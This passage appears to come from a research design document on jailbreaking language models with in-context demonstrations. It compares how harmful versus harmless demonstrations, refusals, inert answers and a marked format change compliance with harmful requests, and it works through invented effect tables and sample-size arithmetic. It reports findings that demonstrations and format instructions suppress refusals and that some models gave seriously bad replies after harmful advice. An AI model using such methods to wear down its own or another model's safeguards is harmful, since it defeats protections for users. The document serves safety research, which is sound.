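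Some test requests get an answer even without demonstrations, which leaves little room for compliance to rise. Removing them is reasonable but introduces a bias. A model that refuses a borderline request half the time may happen to refuse it during selection and answer it later, which would look like an effect of the demonstrations. Jordan avoided this by selecting requests first and then remeasuring the compliance rate without any earlier turns during the experiment.

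The order of demonstrations matters less here than in Dai and Patel's mixed prompts, because each prompt contains only one kind. The last few could still have the most influence, so each prompt should use a new random selection in a new random order. Matched conditions can share the same selection and order, with the harmful requests in one and their rewrites in the other.

Finally, the prompt should contain no added instruction, so that the model learns the marked format from the demonstrations alone. Kim and colleagues' role-play instruction makes their results hard to interpret, and even an instruction about format can remove refusals. Epifantsev and colleagues found that a single-letter instruction suppressed signs of refusal equally well in the system prompt and in the user's message, but a sentence that only described the task as multiple choice did not.

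### What each account predicts

The table gives the predicted change in compliance with harmful test requests, except where noted. The fifth account is a combination in which format helps only when the demonstrations also show the answering rule.

| Account | Harmful requests instead of harmless ones, with inert answers | Inert answers instead of refusals, with harmful requests | Informative answers instead of inert ones | Marked format instead of unmarked |
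| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format | No change | No change if the layout is the same | No change | Rises, even when the demonstrations are refusals |
| General compliance | No change | Rises, and by as much as with harmless requests | No change | No change |
| Answering rule | Rises | Rises, and by more than with harmless requests | No change | No change |
| Harmful information | No change | No change | No change, but replies on the same topic contain more harmful information | No change |
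| Format and answering rule together | Rises, and by more in the marked format | Rises, and by more in the marked format | No change | Rises only when the assistant answers harmful requests |
| Prompt length | No change | No change | No change | No change |

If length explains everything, all twelve kinds of demonstration should have the same effect as the unrelated prose.

The format account predicts a rise in compliance only if the marked format suits an answer somewhat better than a refusal. A numbered list probably does, though a refusal can also take that form. The neutral label mainly makes copying easy to count. If the model copies both the list and the label but refuses as often as before, that counts against the format account. If it copies neither, the demonstrations failed to teach the format, so the experiment has not tested that account.

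A rise in compliance after informative answers would not by itself support the harmful-information account, since real answers may just be better evidence that the assistant is helping. Experimenters could distinguish these explanations by comparing demonstrations on the same topic as the test request with demonstrations on other topics. Useful facts should raise compliance mainly when the topics match, while better evidence of helping should also raise it somewhat when they differ.

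### An invented example

The compliance rates in this table are invented. All the demonstrated replies are inert answers.

| Demonstrated requests | Unmarked format | Marked format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | 20% | 20% |
| Harmful | 30% | 46% |

The main effect of a choice is its effect averaged over the levels of the other choice. The marked format adds 0 points when the requests are harmless and 16 when they are harmful, so its main effect is (0 + 16)/2, or 8 points. Harmful requests add 10 points in the unmarked format and 26 in the marked one, so their main effect is (10 + 26)/2, or 18 points.

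The interaction is the difference between the two effects of format, 16 − 0, or 16 points. The two effects of the request give the same result, 26 − 10. The main effect of format, 8 points, is misleading because format adds 16 points when the demonstrations are harmful and none when they are harmless. Researchers who tested only harmful demonstrations might conclude that format alone weakens refusals, while those who tested only harmless ones would find that it has no effect.

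Whether an interaction appears can depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or in odds. If the marked format multiplied the odds of compliance by 1.5 in every condition, a rate of 20% would rise to about 27% and a rate of 50% would rise to 60%. The gains of about 7 and 10 percentage points would suggest a small interaction, even though the effect on the odds is the same. In the invented table, the interaction appears on both scales because the format leaves the odds unchanged in the first row and roughly doubles them in the second.

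Liu and colleagues found this kind of interaction in Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave it either harmful or safe advice of almost the same length, with or without an instruction to continue in the same manner. About 54% of its replies to unrelated questions were seriously bad when the advice was harmful and the instruction was present, compared with 0% to 1.4% in the other three conditions. Testing the instruction only with safe advice would have made it look harmless.

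Their experiment is the closest precedent for this design, but it did not measure refusal, and it included an explicit instruction, which a study of demonstrations should leave out. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same pattern. A separate test compared demonstrations with documents and found no difference for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

### How many replies it would take

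Suppose the true compliance rates in two conditions are 20% and 25%. The number of replies needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which has a 5% chance of a false positive if the rates are equal. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The first factor is 7.84. The sum in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.1875 = 0.3475, and dividing it by 0.05² gives 139. The product of 7.84 and 139 is about 1,090 replies per condition.

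With twelve kinds of demonstration and the two length controls, that makes about 15,300 replies per model. Larger differences take far fewer replies to detect. For example, telling 20% from 30% takes about 290 per condition.

An interaction takes more replies to detect than a simple difference of the same size. It combines four measured rates instead of two, so its variance is about twice as large. Detecting a 5-point interaction at similar rates takes roughly 2,200 replies per condition, while the 16-point interaction in the invented table would take about 240.

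Judge error also increases the required sample size. In a blind human check of 320 replies, Liu and colleagues' judge caught 85% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged about 1% of the others. At that accuracy, true rates of 20% and 25% would appear as 17.9% and 22.1%. This shrinks the gap from 5 points to 4.2 and raises the required sample size from 1,090 to about 1,420.

All these figures assume that the replies are independent, and repeated runs on the same request are not. If a model firmly refuses a request, asking five times yields five refusals and little more information than asking once. A standard correction divides the number of replies by

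1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per request and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same request. Suppose the experimenters obtain 1,090 replies by running 218 requests five times each, and ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 3, so the replies are worth about 363 independent ones. Kim and colleagues' 50 requests with five runs each would be worth about 83. If ρ were 1, they would be worth 50.

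Using the same test requests in every condition recovers some of this precision, because each request is compared with itself and differences in how readily the model answers different requests matter less. But the effect of the demonstrations may also vary from request to request, and more runs cannot remove that uncertainty. In Jordan's experiment, with 60 requests and ten runs of each, most of the variation in the effects came from real differences between requests. Adding requests therefore reduces uncertainty more than adding runs. Dai and Patel's set of requests is large enough for the basic comparison.

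The choice of demonstrations also adds uncertainty. Liu and colleagues drew ten separate sets of examples, and the gap between demonstrations and documents ranged from 11 to 41 points across the sets of financial advice, so an experiment with one fixed set could have found a gap of either size.

### Combinations that studies have already tested

Yang, Hong and colleagues come closest to comparing answers with refusals while keeping the request fixed. They gave eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 cybersecurity requests that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. They placed two invented exchanges before each request, in which the assistant either accepted or refused an identical request. The models complied 75.3% of the time with no earlier exchanges, 57.8% after the refusals and 81.0% after the acceptances. A smaller repeat reproduced the fall after refusals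 but not the rise after acceptances.

They also ran a control on 20 of these requests with replies of equal length. Compliance was 42% after refusals of the same request, 68% after the assistant had helped with an unrelated password reset, and 77% after it had accepted the same request. The rise from 42% to 68% could reflect general compliance, but the password-reset exchanges differ from the refusals in both the request and the reply. Much of the rise may come from the absence of refusals, which had the larger effect in the main test. Adding refusals of the password reset would separate the effect of the request from that of the reply. The rise from 68% to 77% could come from the answering rule or from information in the accepted answer, which concerned exactly the same task. Inert acceptances, which lack that information, would distinguish these explanations.

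Jordan's results suggest that answering even one harmless question can make a model less likely to comply with the next request. The test requests were for negative opinions about a class of institutions, such as which one deserved a particular criticism. All nine models complied less often after answering a neutral question about the same institutions, by 17.8 points on average. This drop resembles the dilution in Dai and Patel's experiment, although the requests here were contentious rather than harmful. Jordan notes that the study did not test a harmless question on an unrelated subject.

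The next table shows which of the twelve combinations researchers have tested before a harmful or doubtful request.

| Demonstrated request and reply | Unmarked format | Marked format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, informative answer | Filled: Dai and Patel varied the number and share, and Zhang and colleagues did so with altered requests | Partly filled: Dai and Patel added fixed openings, but only in mixed prompts |
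| Harmful, inert answer | Empty | Empty |
| Harmful, refusal | Partly filled: Wei and colleagues put refusals before other jailbreaks, and Yang, Hong and colleagues used ambiguous requests | Empty |
| Harmless, informative answer | Filled: Dai and Patel tested prompts with only harmless exchanges, Kim and colleagues added a role-play instruction, and Jordan used one exchange before a contentious request | Partly filled: Dai and Patel's mixed prompts again |
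| Harmless, inert answer | Partly filled: Kim and colleagues used dummy text for the questions as well | Empty |
| Harmless, refusal | Empty: Yang, Hong and colleagues tested it only before harmless requests | Empty |

Researchers could begin by pairing harmful and harmless requests with either inert answers or refusals, all in the unmarked format. None of these four combinations requires a harmful answer. Together they would show whether the gap between answering and refusing is larger for harmful requests, which is where the answering rule and general compliance differ. Detecting a 5-point difference between the gaps for harmful and harmless requests would take roughly 8,700 replies per model, about a fifth of the number Dai and Patel used in each model's regression.
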